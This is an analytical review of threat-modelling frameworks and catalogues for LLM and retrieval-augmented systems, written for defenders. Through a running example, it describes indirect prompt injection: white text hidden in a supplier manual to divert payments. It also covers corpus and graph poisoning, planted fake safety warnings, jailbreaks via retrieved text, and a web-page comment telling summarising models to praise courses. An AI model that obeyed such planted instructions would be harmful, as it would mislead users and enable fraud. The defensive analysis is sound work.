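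Each technique also has a maturity label. "Feasible" means researchers have shown it can work, "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. The labels help a team separate laboratory results from attacks in use, but they depend on how broadly an entry is worded. "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" is Realized, while its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated, so an analyst who chose the broader entry for a stolen dataset would overstate the evidence.

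### The AI Exchange, MAESTRO and LINDDUN

The AI Exchange, a larger OWASP guide, groups threats by the point of attack, separating attacks made through use of a running system from those made during development. OWASP's *Input threats* puts prompt injection in the first group, alongside resource exhaustion and the extraction of sensitive data. The guide also links threats to controls, including in what OWASP's *AI Security Overview* calls a "periodic table". These links help answer Shostack's third question, about what to do.

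MAESTRO, a 2025 threat modelling method, divides systems of AI agents into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Analysts look for threats within each layer and then across layers. In the staff assistant, the clerk's document would enter through data operations and take effect in the foundation model, so an analyst who only examined each layer separately could miss the connection.

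LINDDUN applies to any software that handles personal data. Its seven threat types are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability (people don't know about the processing or cannot influence it), and non-compliance. LINDDUN counts non-repudiation as a threat, although STRIDE treats it as a property to protect. The two methods can therefore lead to opposite recommendations about the staff assistant's chat log. The STRIDE analysis called for a second copy so that nobody could erase a question. If an employee asked how to report a manager, that copy would be permanent evidence that they had asked. The team would have to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it.

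### The eight prompts of PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a short list of threats in the style of STRIDE. It covers only the parts of a system that involve a language model, and analysts still use STRIDE for the whole system. He wrote it for people who call models rather than those who train them, and deliberately left out defences. The examples below apply to the staff assistant.

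| Threat | Question, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone inject instructions? | A supplier hides a line in a manual. |
| Hallucination | What if the model invents more than we can tolerate? | It makes up a clause in the travel policy. |
| Anthropomorphisation | Are we treating the model as a person? | The team tells it to keep salaries secret and trusts it to comply. |
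| Non-explainability | When must we justify an answer, and to whom? | An employee contests a decision based on an answer. |
| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or design? | The chosen model has learned false tax rules. |
| Over-reliance | What does the model decide or control? | Accounts staff pay whatever account number it gives. |
| Missing security engineering | Did we do the other security work? | Nobody reviewed the suppliers' shared passwords. |
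| Biases | Which biases does the model have, and can we accept them? | It describes parental leave differently for men and women. |

Shostack intends these as "prompts, rather than categories". The team starts from a general threat and looks for specific instances, and it doesn't matter if an instance fits several headings or none.

The white paper lists eight threats but nine questions. The extra question is whether the team controls which data the model can access and where that data can end up. Asking it would expose the redundancy plan, but it has no letter in the mnemonic. The closest heading is "missing security engineering", which Shostack calls a catch-all, so a team working only from the mnemonic could easily skip the question.

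### One hidden instruction in four catalogues

The clerk's white text is an indirect prompt injection through a retrieved document, and four of the catalogues have a place for it.

OWASP's top ten covers this attack under its first entry. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition, describes a closely matching scenario in which someone alters a document in a retrieval repository. OWASP mainly adds design advice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 guide recommends assuming an injection will eventually get through, then limiting what the model may do and where its output may go. Like Brauchler's designs, this advice would not stop the clerk's fraud. Because the entry also covers direct injection, a team could check it off without considering injection through documents.

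ATLAS is more exact. MITRE's *Indirect* defines a sub-technique, AML.T0051.001, for prompts that arrive through a separate channel, such as a database or website, and may be hidden from the user. The parent entry, *LLM Prompt Injection*, describes how an injection can give the attacker a foothold for further steps. An analyst can use the ATLAS tactics to lay out the clerk's plan in order. Preparing the manual is Resource Development, uploading it is Initial Access, its survival in the index is Persistence, and the diverted payment is Impact. MITRE's description of Impact includes business processes that look fine but have been altered to benefit the attacker. This sequence suggests several places to interrupt the attack, but ATLAS doesn't rank the threat against the system's other problems.

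The AI Exchange lists the attack as an input threat to a deployed system. It offers the analyst controls to consider, but this grouping draws attention to the moment of use. The clerk uploaded the manual months before anyone asked about payments. Because the planted text stays in the store, the response has to include removing the document and finding the answers it has already influenced.

PHANTOM-B is the least detailed of these catalogues. It gives the team the question of how someone could inject a prompt and a short explanation that instructions can be placed in documents, images or websites. In a comment on his own website, for example, Shostack asks any model that summarises the page to praise his training courses. The team has to identify the supplier portal as an entry point and choose a defence for itself.

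All four leave out the facts that make this attack serious for this company: suppliers can upload files, and staff may trust the account numbers the assistant gives them. Nouyep and colleagues' meta-model for retrieval systems describes a document's path in more detail, but the team still has to supply the business facts.

### Lists of flaws or questions about a design

Shostack thinks lists such as OWASP's are excellent for awareness but a poor basis for threat modelling. He argues in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a list of general vulnerabilities cannot show how a specific architecture will fail. A team asking what goes wrong with language models in general can work through all ten entries on OWASP's list without discovering that suppliers share a password. He also thinks security teams already have too much material, and says PHANTOM-B can be applied to any deployment in under an hour.

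One argument for OWASP and ATLAS is their detail. The question "How could someone prompt inject?" helps people who already know some ways to do it, but a newcomer may think only of a user typing rude commands. A catalogue with scenarios and case studies supplies the missing examples, as a list of standard attacks did for the replayed sales figures.

Another argument for threat catalogues is that they give teams a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports from consulting experience that without one, teams often overlook risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. An identifier such as AML.T0051.001 lets a designer, a tester and an incident responder know that they mean the same technique. PHANTOM-B's headings are too broad to identify individual techniques.

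Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found that NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP categorise prompt injection differently and agree on little except the split between direct and indirect injection. None of the more than 20 public injection datasets in their survey used a standard set of attack categories. OWASP now maps its entries to those of NIST and MITRE, which helps readers compare the catalogues but doesn't make the categories equivalent.

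Shostack's white paper compares the tools in a table, in which he rates his own method and its competitors. The ratings are his judgment and are not based on a study.

| Tool | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Threat uniqueness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | High | Low |
| OWASP Top 10 | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| AI Exchange | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| ATLAS | High | High | Medium | High |
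| Google SAIF, a framework for practitioners | Medium | Low | High | High |

Even on these ratings, PHANTOM-B's advantage is narrow. SAIF takes more effort to learn but is just as easy to use and has more detail. The "threat uniqueness" column also combines two kinds of overlap. OWASP scores low because its own entries overlap, while ATLAS scores lower for overlapping with ATT&CK, a separate catalogue. Shostack did not rate MAESTRO on uniqueness or detail. He rated its effort to learn as very high because it doesn't follow the four questions.

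He says he developed and validated PHANTOM-B with large cloud companies and major financial institutions, but neither the white paper nor the announcement gives results. A fair test would give similar teams the same design and compare the threats they found with each tool.

The two approaches overlap, since PHANTOM-B is itself a list and a team can turn any OWASP entry into a question. For example, "Vector and embedding weaknesses" becomes "who could learn something from our index that they aren't allowed to read in the original?", which leads directly to the redundancy plan. PHANTOM-B suits a first discussion of a design, while the longer catalogues are more useful afterwards, when the team needs concrete attacks to check for and names for what it has found.

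### Why counting categories misleads

Researchers and vendors often summarise a threat model by the number of catalogue categories it covers. Suppose the clerk's manual contains the false statement about the account number but no hidden instruction. An analyst could file this under data and model poisoning, misinformation, or vector and embedding weaknesses. If the manual also contains the hidden instruction, prompt injection applies too.

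One threat model might list a single threat, this manual, tagged with all four entries, and so cover four of OWASP's ten categories. Another might list ten separate routes for prompt injection, including the supplier portal, employees' uploads and the chat log, and cover only one category.

The categories also differ in breadth. Supply chain covers every outside model, dataset and library, whereas hidden context exposure covers one kind of leak. Shostack classes both sensitive information disclosure and the older version of hidden context exposure as information disclosure in STRIDE. A threat model that includes both therefore covers two OWASP categories but only one STRIDE type. In ATLAS, a threat model with one technique for each of the 16 tactics would cover every tactic but only about 11% of the 140 techniques and sub-techniques that existed in November 2025.

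Covering every OWASP entry may not be desirable. A team that rightly ignores excessive agency for the staff assistant can cover at most nine of the ten. Coverage also depends on the edition, since LLM08 meant vector and embedding weaknesses in 2025 and means hidden context exposure in 2026. Counts such as those in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison of the OWASP entries found with three methods are easier to judge when the individual threats are listed beside them.

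### How severity depends on the design

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) try to fit a general threat catalogue to particular kinds of system by describing the system first. Their systematic review began with 2,217 references and ended with 198 papers on attacks or defences. From these they compiled threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, rated the severity of each, and identified the kinds of system it applies to. They then used STRIDE to analyse some of those systems.

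Each scenario has a stage of development or operation, a use case, and up to seven design choices, such as where the data comes from, whether users share the model, and which outside resources the model can reach. The staff assistant needs two scenarios. One covers preparing its documents, a development use case with private data on the company's premises. The other covers answering questions, a chatbot use case with a text box and access to a database.

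The second description only partly fits the staff assistant. Moia and colleagues define a chatbot as a system in which the user fully controls what the model receives, but a supplier controls some of the staff assistant's input. Their other option, an application that queries the model on the user's behalf, doesn't allow a text box. An analyst who relied on the chatbot label could overlook the boundary where retrieved passages enter the prompt.

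The list of threats also depends on what researchers publish and which papers reviewers select. A new kind of attack makes a better paper than a neglected list of who may read a document, though the second may be the more common fault. During screening, the review team used its own judgement to exclude 106 papers for lacking substantial discussion and 93 for limited relevance.

Tying severity to a scenario is still sensible, because the same injection can do very different amounts of damage. CVSS, a public system for scoring vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, makes the difference easy to calculate. When an attack stays within one security authority, version 3.1 uses

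score = *E* + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)],

rounded up to one decimal place. *E* measures how easy the attack is. *C*, *I* and *A* measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The clerk attacks over a network with an ordinary account, without special conditions, and needs an employee to ask a question. This gives *E* ≈ 2.07 in every row below.

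| Version of the staff assistant | *C* | *I* | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only writes answers | 0 | 0.22 | 3.5 | Low |
| Can also change payment records | 0 | 0.56 | 5.7 | Medium |
| Can also email confidential files | 0.56 | 0.56 | 7.3 | High |

The hidden line could enter by the same route in all three versions, but the severity rating rises with each power the system gains. A catalogue that gave indirect prompt injection one fixed severity would be wrong for at least two of the versions. CVSS rates damage to the computer system, and in the first version the only such damage is a false answer. Its score, the lowest of the three, therefore leaves out the money lost when someone in accounts believes that answer.

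## Threat catalogues built for retrieval-augmented systems

General catalogues leave the analyst to work out where an attack could enter a retrieval system and which parts it would affect. Several research groups have therefore collected published attacks on RAG systems and arranged them by where they act. The most detailed result is the security meta-model that Nouyep and colleagues released in October 2026. A meta-model defines what kinds of entry a catalogue can contain and how they connect, so others can add attacks without redesigning the catalogue.

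### From 43 publications to 41 risks

Nouyep and colleagues searched three databases for work up to February 2026. They kept papers that described at least one RAG-specific attack or defence in enough detail to show where it acts and what it damages. This left 43 publications, of which 31 covered attacks, nine covered defences and three proposed frameworks.

| Kind of entry | Number | What it describes |
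|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | 8 | A part of the system that an attacker can reach |
| Attack | 38 | Something an attacker does |
| Weakness | 12 | An underlying flaw from MITRE's CWE list |
| Risk | 41 | A harmful consequence |
| Mitigation | 72 | A measure against a risk or a weakness |

The eight surfaces are document ingestion, queries, retrieval, generation, knowledge graphs, non-text inputs such as images, conversation memory, and orchestration (the part that lets a model plan and take actions).

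The entries form a causal chain. A RAG system exposes surfaces, and each surface enables certain attacks. An attack exploits a weakness and creates a risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Every mitigation reduces a risk, but only preventive ones also remove a weakness. In the staff assistant, deleting a planted document would limit the damage but leave the weakness that let it in, while checking who wrote each file before accepting it would help remove that weakness.

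### Eight rules for adding a link

Anyone who adds an attack has to follow eight rules. The last column applies them to corpus poisoning.

| Rule | Link | Condition | Corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR1 | System to surface | The relevant module is active and attackers can reach it | The system takes in documents, so it exposes the ingestion surface |
| IR2 | Surface to attack | At least one publication documents this way in | *PoisonedRAG* does |
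| IR3 | Attack to weakness | MITRE's list of attack patterns connects them, or an analyst traces the root cause | CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity |
| IR4 | Attack to risk | One direct consequence, plus any knock-on effects in the literature | R8, with poisoned text in the document store |
| IR5 | Risk to asset | The analyst identifies what the attack harms | The document store |
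| IR6 | Risk to security property | Disclosure harms confidentiality, modification harms integrity, and denial harms availability | Integrity |
| IR7 | Mitigation to risk | There is evidence that the measure reduces likelihood or impact | 11 mitigations |
| IR8 | Mitigation to weakness | The measure is preventive | Any of the 11 that prevent the attack can also link to CWE-345 |

The clerk's manual fits this chain if it contains only the false account number. If it contains a hidden instruction, it belongs to the chain for indirect prompt injection, which starts at the generation surface and leads to risk R9. Both versions arrive through the same upload, so a team that looked up only the ingestion surface could miss the hidden instruction.

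A link from a mitigation to a risk can have a weak basis, because IR7 accepts logical deduction and defences suggested in attack papers, as well as dedicated defence papers, CWE advice, and standards. There was therefore some reason to expect each of the 11 mitigations for R8 to help, but they may not all have been tested.

### Filtering the catalogue for one deployment

Many of the 41 risks depend on how a system is set up, so Nouyep and colleagues provide an algorithm to filter them. The user describes a deployment by its type (text, graph-based or multimodal), the source of its documents, its network exposure, whether it remembers conversations, whether it can take actions, and where the language model runs. The algorithm first labels every risk "normal", then applies a table of rules to remove risks that cannot occur and relabel others as mitigated or aggravated.

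The paper's example is a public shop search that handles images, takes documents from open sources, remembers conversations and uses a cloud-hosted model. The same rules also give results for the staff assistant and for a sealed archive, which contains only text from internal sources, runs its model on-premises on an isolated network and does not remember conversations. None of the three systems can take actions.

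| Rule | Shop search | Sealed archive | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge graph: remove R17 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Not multimodal: remove R24, R25, R29, R39 | | Applies | Applies |
| Isolated network: remove R22, R40 | | Applies | |
| No memory: remove R16 | | Applies | |
| Internal documents only: mark R8, R11, R19, R20 as mitigated | | Applies | |
| Cloud or hybrid model: mark R2, R6, R7 as aggravated | Applies | | |
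| Can take actions: add the orchestration surface | | | |
| **Risks remaining** | **41 − 1 = 40** | **41 − 8 = 33** | **41 − 5 = 36** |

The method leaves 40 risks for the shop search, three of them aggravated, and 33 for the archive, four of them mitigated. These are the most and the fewest risks that any set of answers can produce. The maximum is 40 because the method allows each deployment only one type, so it cannot describe a shop search that handles images and also uses a knowledge graph.

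Filtering therefore shortens the list only slightly. Nouyep and colleagues acknowledge this for the shop search, and say the main benefit is to separate risks that deserve different priority. But the rules never affect 26 of the 41 risks, and all 36 that remain for the staff assistant have the label "normal". Suppliers log in to upload files, which makes the source "authenticated". No rule uses that value, so the result is the same as for documents from anyone on the internet. Giving the assistant the leave-booking tool would not change the list either, because the tool would activate the orchestration surface, for which the catalogue has no dedicated attacks.

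The method does give teams a repeatable starting point, since two teams that describe a system the same way will get the same list. A team that later opens its archive to outside documents can also see immediately that four poisoning risks are no longer mitigated. But the method misses some differences between deployments. Its rules treat hybrid systems like cloud systems, while *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies extra problems where local and cloud components meet, such as mismatched privacy policies. The review also covers federated systems, which keep data with several separate owners and have their own poisoning and leakage problems.

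### Where the attacks and the gaps are

Document ingestion is the entry point for 16 of the 38 attacks (42%), and 14 of those are poisoning attacks. In a larger review, Xu and colleagues classified 64 attack papers by where the attack first acts, and 42 described attacks that begin with poisoning before retrieval. Only four of the 56 defence papers in the review described defences that act mainly at that stage. Filters that act later can also stop planted text, but many of them look for text that seems abnormal, and newer poisoned documents are fluent and similar to the rest of the store.

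The two reviews differ on whether researchers neglect defence in general. Nouyep and colleagues found more than three attack papers for every defence paper, while Xu and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of each. The overall shortage may therefore result from which papers were chosen, but the evidence for a shortage of defences at ingestion is stronger.

Five risks in the meta-model have no documented mitigation.

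| Risk | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| R17, graph poisoning | Distorts the network of facts that the system extracts from documents |
| R33, silver noise | Fills the search results with passages that contain only part of the answer |
| R34, inter-context conflict | Plants a passage that contradicts a genuine one |
| R35, soft ad | Works an advertisement into an otherwise useful passage |
| R36, white denial of service | Adds a fake safety warning telling the model to refuse |

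Three of the five affect the system's answers, and Nouyep and colleagues conclude that researchers have neglected output integrity. However, R33 to R36 are the four attacks that Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed for their *SafeRAG* benchmark, specifically to get past existing retrievers, filters and models. They used the attacks to test 14 RAG components. Most of the gap therefore comes from a single paper.

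*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports a graph-poisoning attack that reduced the accuracy of a graph-based system's answers from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text. The catalogue entry saying that nothing mitigates graph poisoning is already out of date. Yingyan He (2026) reviews several defences in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. One checks each step of a multi-step question and removes suspicious facts from the graph. Another labels sources by credibility, which cut the success rate of one graph attack from 89.2% to 45.7%.

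He also tested three layers of defence on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The layers check the source of retrieved documents, the facts in the graph, and the final answer. Six of the seven combinations reduced attacks to the target level, but every combination that included the answer check did so by refusing 69–80% of poisoned queries, and accuracy on an unpoisoned system fell by up to 74 percentage points. Checking sources had no measurable side effects in the main setup, but it excludes every document missing from an approved list. None of the layers inspected the graph's text descriptions, which carry no record of their source, so poisoned text could still reach the model through them. A catalogue that only links mitigations to risks omits these side effects and the attack routes that remain.

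### Questions about hosting and data sources

*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) contains a much shorter catalogue of 11 risks and 13 mitigations, drawn from academic papers, blog posts and industry reports. A matrix shows which mitigations are relevant to each risk. Nouyep and colleagues used this work as a starting point, and several risk numbers, including R2, R4, R8 and R9, have the same meaning in both catalogues.

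The matrix is quick to use but does not show how well each mitigation works. It lists the same seven mitigations for corpus poisoning, indirect prompt injection and indirect jailbreaks, in which retrieved text gets the model to bypass its safety rules. One of them, a distance threshold, discards passages that are not close enough to the question. This removes irrelevant text but is a poor defence against *PoisonedRAG*, since one version of that attack copies the target question into the planted passage to make it rank highly.

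According to Nouyep and colleagues, this framework has no filtering by deployment. However, its guidance includes questions about where the system runs and who can change the documents, which can serve as a simple filter. The team can drop two risks of disclosure to a cloud provider if the system runs on the company's own premises, and corpus poisoning if only trusted administrators can change the documents. For the sealed archive, these two questions could remove three of the 11 risks, a larger share than the eight of 41 that the algorithm removes.

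### Membership inference as a game

In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) define a few threats mathematically instead of listing many. They distinguish four kinds of attacker by whether the attacker can see inside the system and whether they already know some of its data. Their main example is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is in the store. This can be harmful even if the attacker never reads the document, for example if an employee learns that the staff assistant's store contains a secret redundancy plan for their office.

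The definition is a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system.

1. The challenger flips a fair coin to set *b* to 1 or 0, and chooses a document store *D*.
2. If *b* = 1, the challenger picks a document *d*\* from inside *D*. If *b* = 0, the challenger picks *d*\* from outside it.
3. The attacker submits a query *q*.
4. The system retrieves the *k* most relevant documents, *D_q* = *R*(*q*, *D*; *k*), and generates an answer, *y* = *G*(*q*, *D_q*).
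5. The challenger gives the attacker *q*, *y* and *d*\*.
6. The attacker guesses whether *d*\* was in the store, and wins if the guess *b̂* equals *b*.

Random guessing wins half the time, so the system is private if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better:

|Pr[*b̂* = *b*] − ½| ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is negligibly small.

The order of the steps makes the system look more private than it is, because the attacker has to choose a question before learning which document to target. Suppose the store holds 10,000 documents, and the system retrieves 20 of them and repeats them word for word. If the challenger picks *d*\* at random, an attacker without inside knowledge has only a 0.2% chance of retrieving it when it is in the store. The best strategy wins about 50.1% of the time, so the system would seem almost perfectly private even though it recites its documents. Real attackers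 usually know what they are looking for, as in the paper's example of someone searching for a named patient's diagnosis. If the challenger revealed *d*\* before step 3, the attacker could ask about it directly and would nearly always win.

Arzanipour and colleagues propose a defence that adds random noise to the retriever's relevance scores. They say this gives differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the output. For a process *M*, two stores *D* and *D′* that differ by one document, and any set of outputs *S*, differential privacy requires

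Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e^ε* · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*,

where smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean stronger privacy. Noisy scores cannot achieve this in a useful retriever. Let *D* include the redundancy plan and *D′* be the same store without it, and let *S* be all the search results that contain the plan. The retriever cannot return the plan from *D′*, so the probability on the right is zero. The chance of retrieving the plan from *D* must then be at most *δ*, whatever the question, and even the five managers would almost never find it. The noise would have to enter later, when the system turns the passages into an answer.

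Their formal definition of poisoning is also too simple. Under it, an attack succeeds as soon as the system retrieves a planted document, even if the answer stays correct. In He's experiment, one planted passage per question was enough for the system to retrieve poisoned text every time, which would be a 100% success rate under this definition. Even with five passages per question, the system gave the attacker's answer for only 33 of 150 questions, or 22%.

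### Poisoning by outsiders and insiders

Ward and Harguess trace how a poisoner reaches the document store. An outsider must first study the organisation, prepare an attack and find a way in, which takes up the first five steps of their attack sequence. An insider starts at the sixth step, the poisoning itself, so can act faster and may be harder to detect. The clerk is an intermediate case, an outsider with a legitimate account.

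The insider path affects how much protection internal documents provide. Ammann and colleagues drop corpus poisoning as a threat if only trusted administrators can change the data. Nouyep and colleagues keep it and mark it as mitigated, which is safer because trusted staff make mistakes.

Ward and Harguess also score the risk of poisoning as likelihood multiplied by impact. Before controls, the score is 6.63 × 3, or about 19.9. After controls such as vetting documents and monitoring the system, it is 4.63 × 1.5, or about 6.9. They estimated both sets of scores and did not attack a system to check them, so the reduction is a prediction. They recommend testing it with simulated attacks.

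### Leaks of private information

*SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy and describes eight types of attack and five places where information can leak: the original documents, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answer, and the user's prompt. Knowing where a leak starts helps a team decide where to put the defence. For example, removing names from the original documents protects every later stage, but the assistant can then no longer answer questions that need those names.

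They also score each mitigation from 0 to 1 for relevance and maturity. Access control for stored data scores 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. The relevance score depends on how much attention papers give to a mitigation, so these figures suggest that researchers often discuss access control but have rarely developed it into something others can reproduce and use. The review also found that most work on document leaks concerns removing personal details, and much less concerns employees seeing files they have no right to read, as with the redundancy plan.

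### How complete a catalogue from the literature can be

Published attacks can show that a threat exists, but a system may still be vulnerable to attacks missing from the catalogue. Nouyep and colleagues report that the structure of their meta-model stopped changing after 35 publications, and that the last eight required no new kinds of entry or link. This is good evidence that the structure can hold the attacks in those papers, but it is little help in estimating how many attacks are missing, because each new paper can add attacks without changing the structure.

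The meta-model also draws on a small sample of 43 works. Xu and colleagues found 552 eligible works on RAG security up to April 2026, but their search had a different scope and used a language model for screening, so the difference in counts does not measure what the smaller catalogue lacks. Their own review covers only 135 works, most of which experts selected from the 552.

Comparing the meta-model with OWASP's 2025 list does not settle the matter either. The meta-model's paper counts seven of the list's ten entries as fully covered. One of the seven is improper output handling, which the paper matches to conflicting passages, hidden advertisements and fake safety warnings. The OWASP entry is about other software using the model's output without checking it, and none of those three threats involves that.

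Nearly every risk in the meta-model comes from an attack, so an analyst who follows its chains may overlook accidents. The leak of the redundancy plan would fit under R2, the leakage of stored data, but it needed no attacker, whereas the example chain for R2 begins with someone deliberately extracting data. The meta-model also treats attacks one at a time, so it omits combinations such as the exploit against Bard that Brauchler described, which used both a prompt injection and a data leak.

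One person extracted the entries from the papers, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have extracted the same ones. Given the same entries, the eight rules always produce the same links, but they cannot correct a misreading of a paper. Nouyep and colleagues have not yet tried the catalogue on production systems or with practitioners. They propose a study in which architects, security managers, testers and data protection officers each use it to answer a question about a real deployment.

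## Case studies of the methods applied to working systems

Researchers have applied other threat modelling methods to a small firm's reporting software, a healthcare assistant and OpenAI's platform for custom chatbots. Only the researchers studying custom chatbots attacked a live system. For the other two, researchers analysed a diagram and judged the threats on paper.

### A firm that turns emails into market reports

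Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three threat modelling methods on software from a small or medium-sized firm. The software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports tailored to each customer, using language models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Its data-flow diagram has two external entities, 10 processes, 27 data flows and seven data stores. Analysing it with STRIDE-per-element would involve 2×2 + 10×6 + 27×3 + 7×3 = 166 questions.

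The researchers examined only the four processes that use generative AI and the flows into and out of them. This scope suited a search for AI-specific threats but excluded all seven data stores and any ordinary software that later uses the models' output.

Researchers at Ericsson wrote *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024) for future 6G mobile networks that offer AI to customers as a service. In their method, an analyst sorts the parts of a system into data, model, environment and process, then works through a list of STRIDE threats and mitigations for each group. The lists include established attacks on machine learning, such as model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and membership inference.

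Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) drew a diagram of how developers build AI software and mapped attacks from research on adversarial AI onto it. They tried the method, called ADMIn (attacks on dataset, model and input), on two real products.

ThreatFinderAI is a web-based tool by von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. It has seven steps.

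1. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system with ordinary symbols and 72 extra ones for AI assets.
3. The software reads the list of assets from the diagram.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency.
5. The user keeps the threats that apply.
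6. The software suggests controls from the same sources.
7. The user can estimate the financial losses that remain.

In the last step, an expert gives one range for the cost of an incident and another for the number of incidents. ThreatFinderAI fits a log-normal distribution to the cost and a Poisson distribution to the number, then runs 100,000 simulations. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that one diverted payment from the staff assistant's company would cost between £5,000 and £200,000, and expects one every two years. The average cost per incident is then about £59,000, and the average annual loss about £30,000. About 61% of simulated years (*e*^−0.5) contain no incident, so the median loss is £0, which the tool would display as the "expected loss". A manager would need to look at the whole loss curve to notice the risk.

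### Four of nine categories

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues themselves applied the methods and matched the resulting threats to OWASP's 2025 list. The table lists the parts of the diagram where they found a threat with each method.

| OWASP entry | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
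| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
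| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Applicable entries found** | **3 of 9 (33%)** | **4 of 9 (44%)** | **4 of 9 (44%)** |

The researchers conclude that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support. It flagged 21 combinations of threat and diagram element, compared with 18 for ADMIn and 15 for the AI-as-a-Service framework, but it found the same four kinds of threat as ADMIn.

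The AI-as-a-Service framework's lower score depends on how the researchers matched threats to entries. They didn't count its "evasion" threat as indirect prompt injection, although they describe it in similar terms, as manipulating outside input to change a model's behaviour or bypass its intended processing. Counting it would give all three methods the same score. They did give the framework credit for data poisoning, which it doesn't list explicitly, because STRIDE's tampering type can cover it.

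### Why the same five entries were missing

All three methods focus on what an attacker does to data, a model or an input. Several of the missing entries concern what the rest of the system does with a model's output, even when the model is working normally. ADMIn has no category for attacks through outputs, so nothing prompts the analyst to consider improper output handling or misinformation. Excessive agency results from the permissions designers grant and can occur without an attack on the model. The diagrams also omitted the supply chain, although this firm depends on an outside company's models.

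ThreatFinderAI can suggest a threat only if the relevant asset is on the diagram and one of its sources lists the threat. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* identifies three entries in an older OWASP list with no direct equivalent in the version of ATLAS available in 2024: insecure output handling, excessive agency and overreliance. These correspond closely to three of the five gaps. The gap for system prompt leakage is harder to explain this way, because ThreatFinderAI has a symbol for prompts. It may exist because the researchers left out any match that seemed unclear.

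One case can show that a method misses a kind of threat, and these gaps would probably recur elsewhere because they come from the methods' lists. But 33% and 44% are poor estimates of how much the methods would find in general, because they come from one system and one group of analysts, and a single threat was enough to count a whole category as found.

The study also provides little information about retrieval, since the entry on vectors and embeddings did not apply. The customers' PDFs resemble the clerk's manual because outsiders write them and a model reads them, but the study did not test whether any of the methods would reveal an index that does not enforce access rights.

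### What the developers thought

Seven members of the firm's development team rated the methods on seven dimensions, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every dimension. All three methods did worst on threats that involve human behaviour.

The developers had not used the methods, so their view that ThreatFinderAI would take relatively little effort was a prediction. They had read a report describing each method, its results and its coverage of OWASP's list, so their ratings cannot independently confirm that coverage.

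The ratings also don't fully match the results. The developers rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for revealing threats they would otherwise have missed, but of the two, only ADMIn had identified prompt injection, which one developer called "a real eye-opener". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn was rated lower because much of it concerns attacks on models, and this firm doesn't develop its own models.

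The developers' comments about adoption are more useful because they know their own routine. They wanted templates, a short training session, and a link to the ticketing system so that each threat would have an owner.

### A healthcare assistant on paper

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, by Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi, analyses a realistic but undeployed design for an assistant that uses medical records to answer questions from patients and clinicians. They adapted the design from openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots, and assumed that the operator would run the model on its own infrastructure.

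Their diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four stores and 33 flows. They applied STRIDE-per-element but published the answers for only one element of each kind, or four of the 49, so readers cannot check most of the analysis. They sorted the threats into three families:

- Conventional threats target ordinary infrastructure, for example through stolen passwords.
- Adversarial threats target the model itself, for example by copying it through repeated queries.
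- Conversational threats manipulate what the model reads, as prompt injection does.

One attack can combine all three, since someone may need a stolen password before querying the model or injecting a prompt. The researchers placed eight trust boundaries around the user, the healthcare platform, the outside resources, the orchestrator (which plans and runs tasks), the model, the outside model supplier, the model management system and the logs. They focused on flows crossing these boundaries and assumed that flows inside them were secure, which Hernan and colleagues advise against.

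Prompt injection appeared both in the flow from the user and at the model, so the team can filter the input or train the model to resist. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that these tasks often belong to security engineers and data scientists who work separately.

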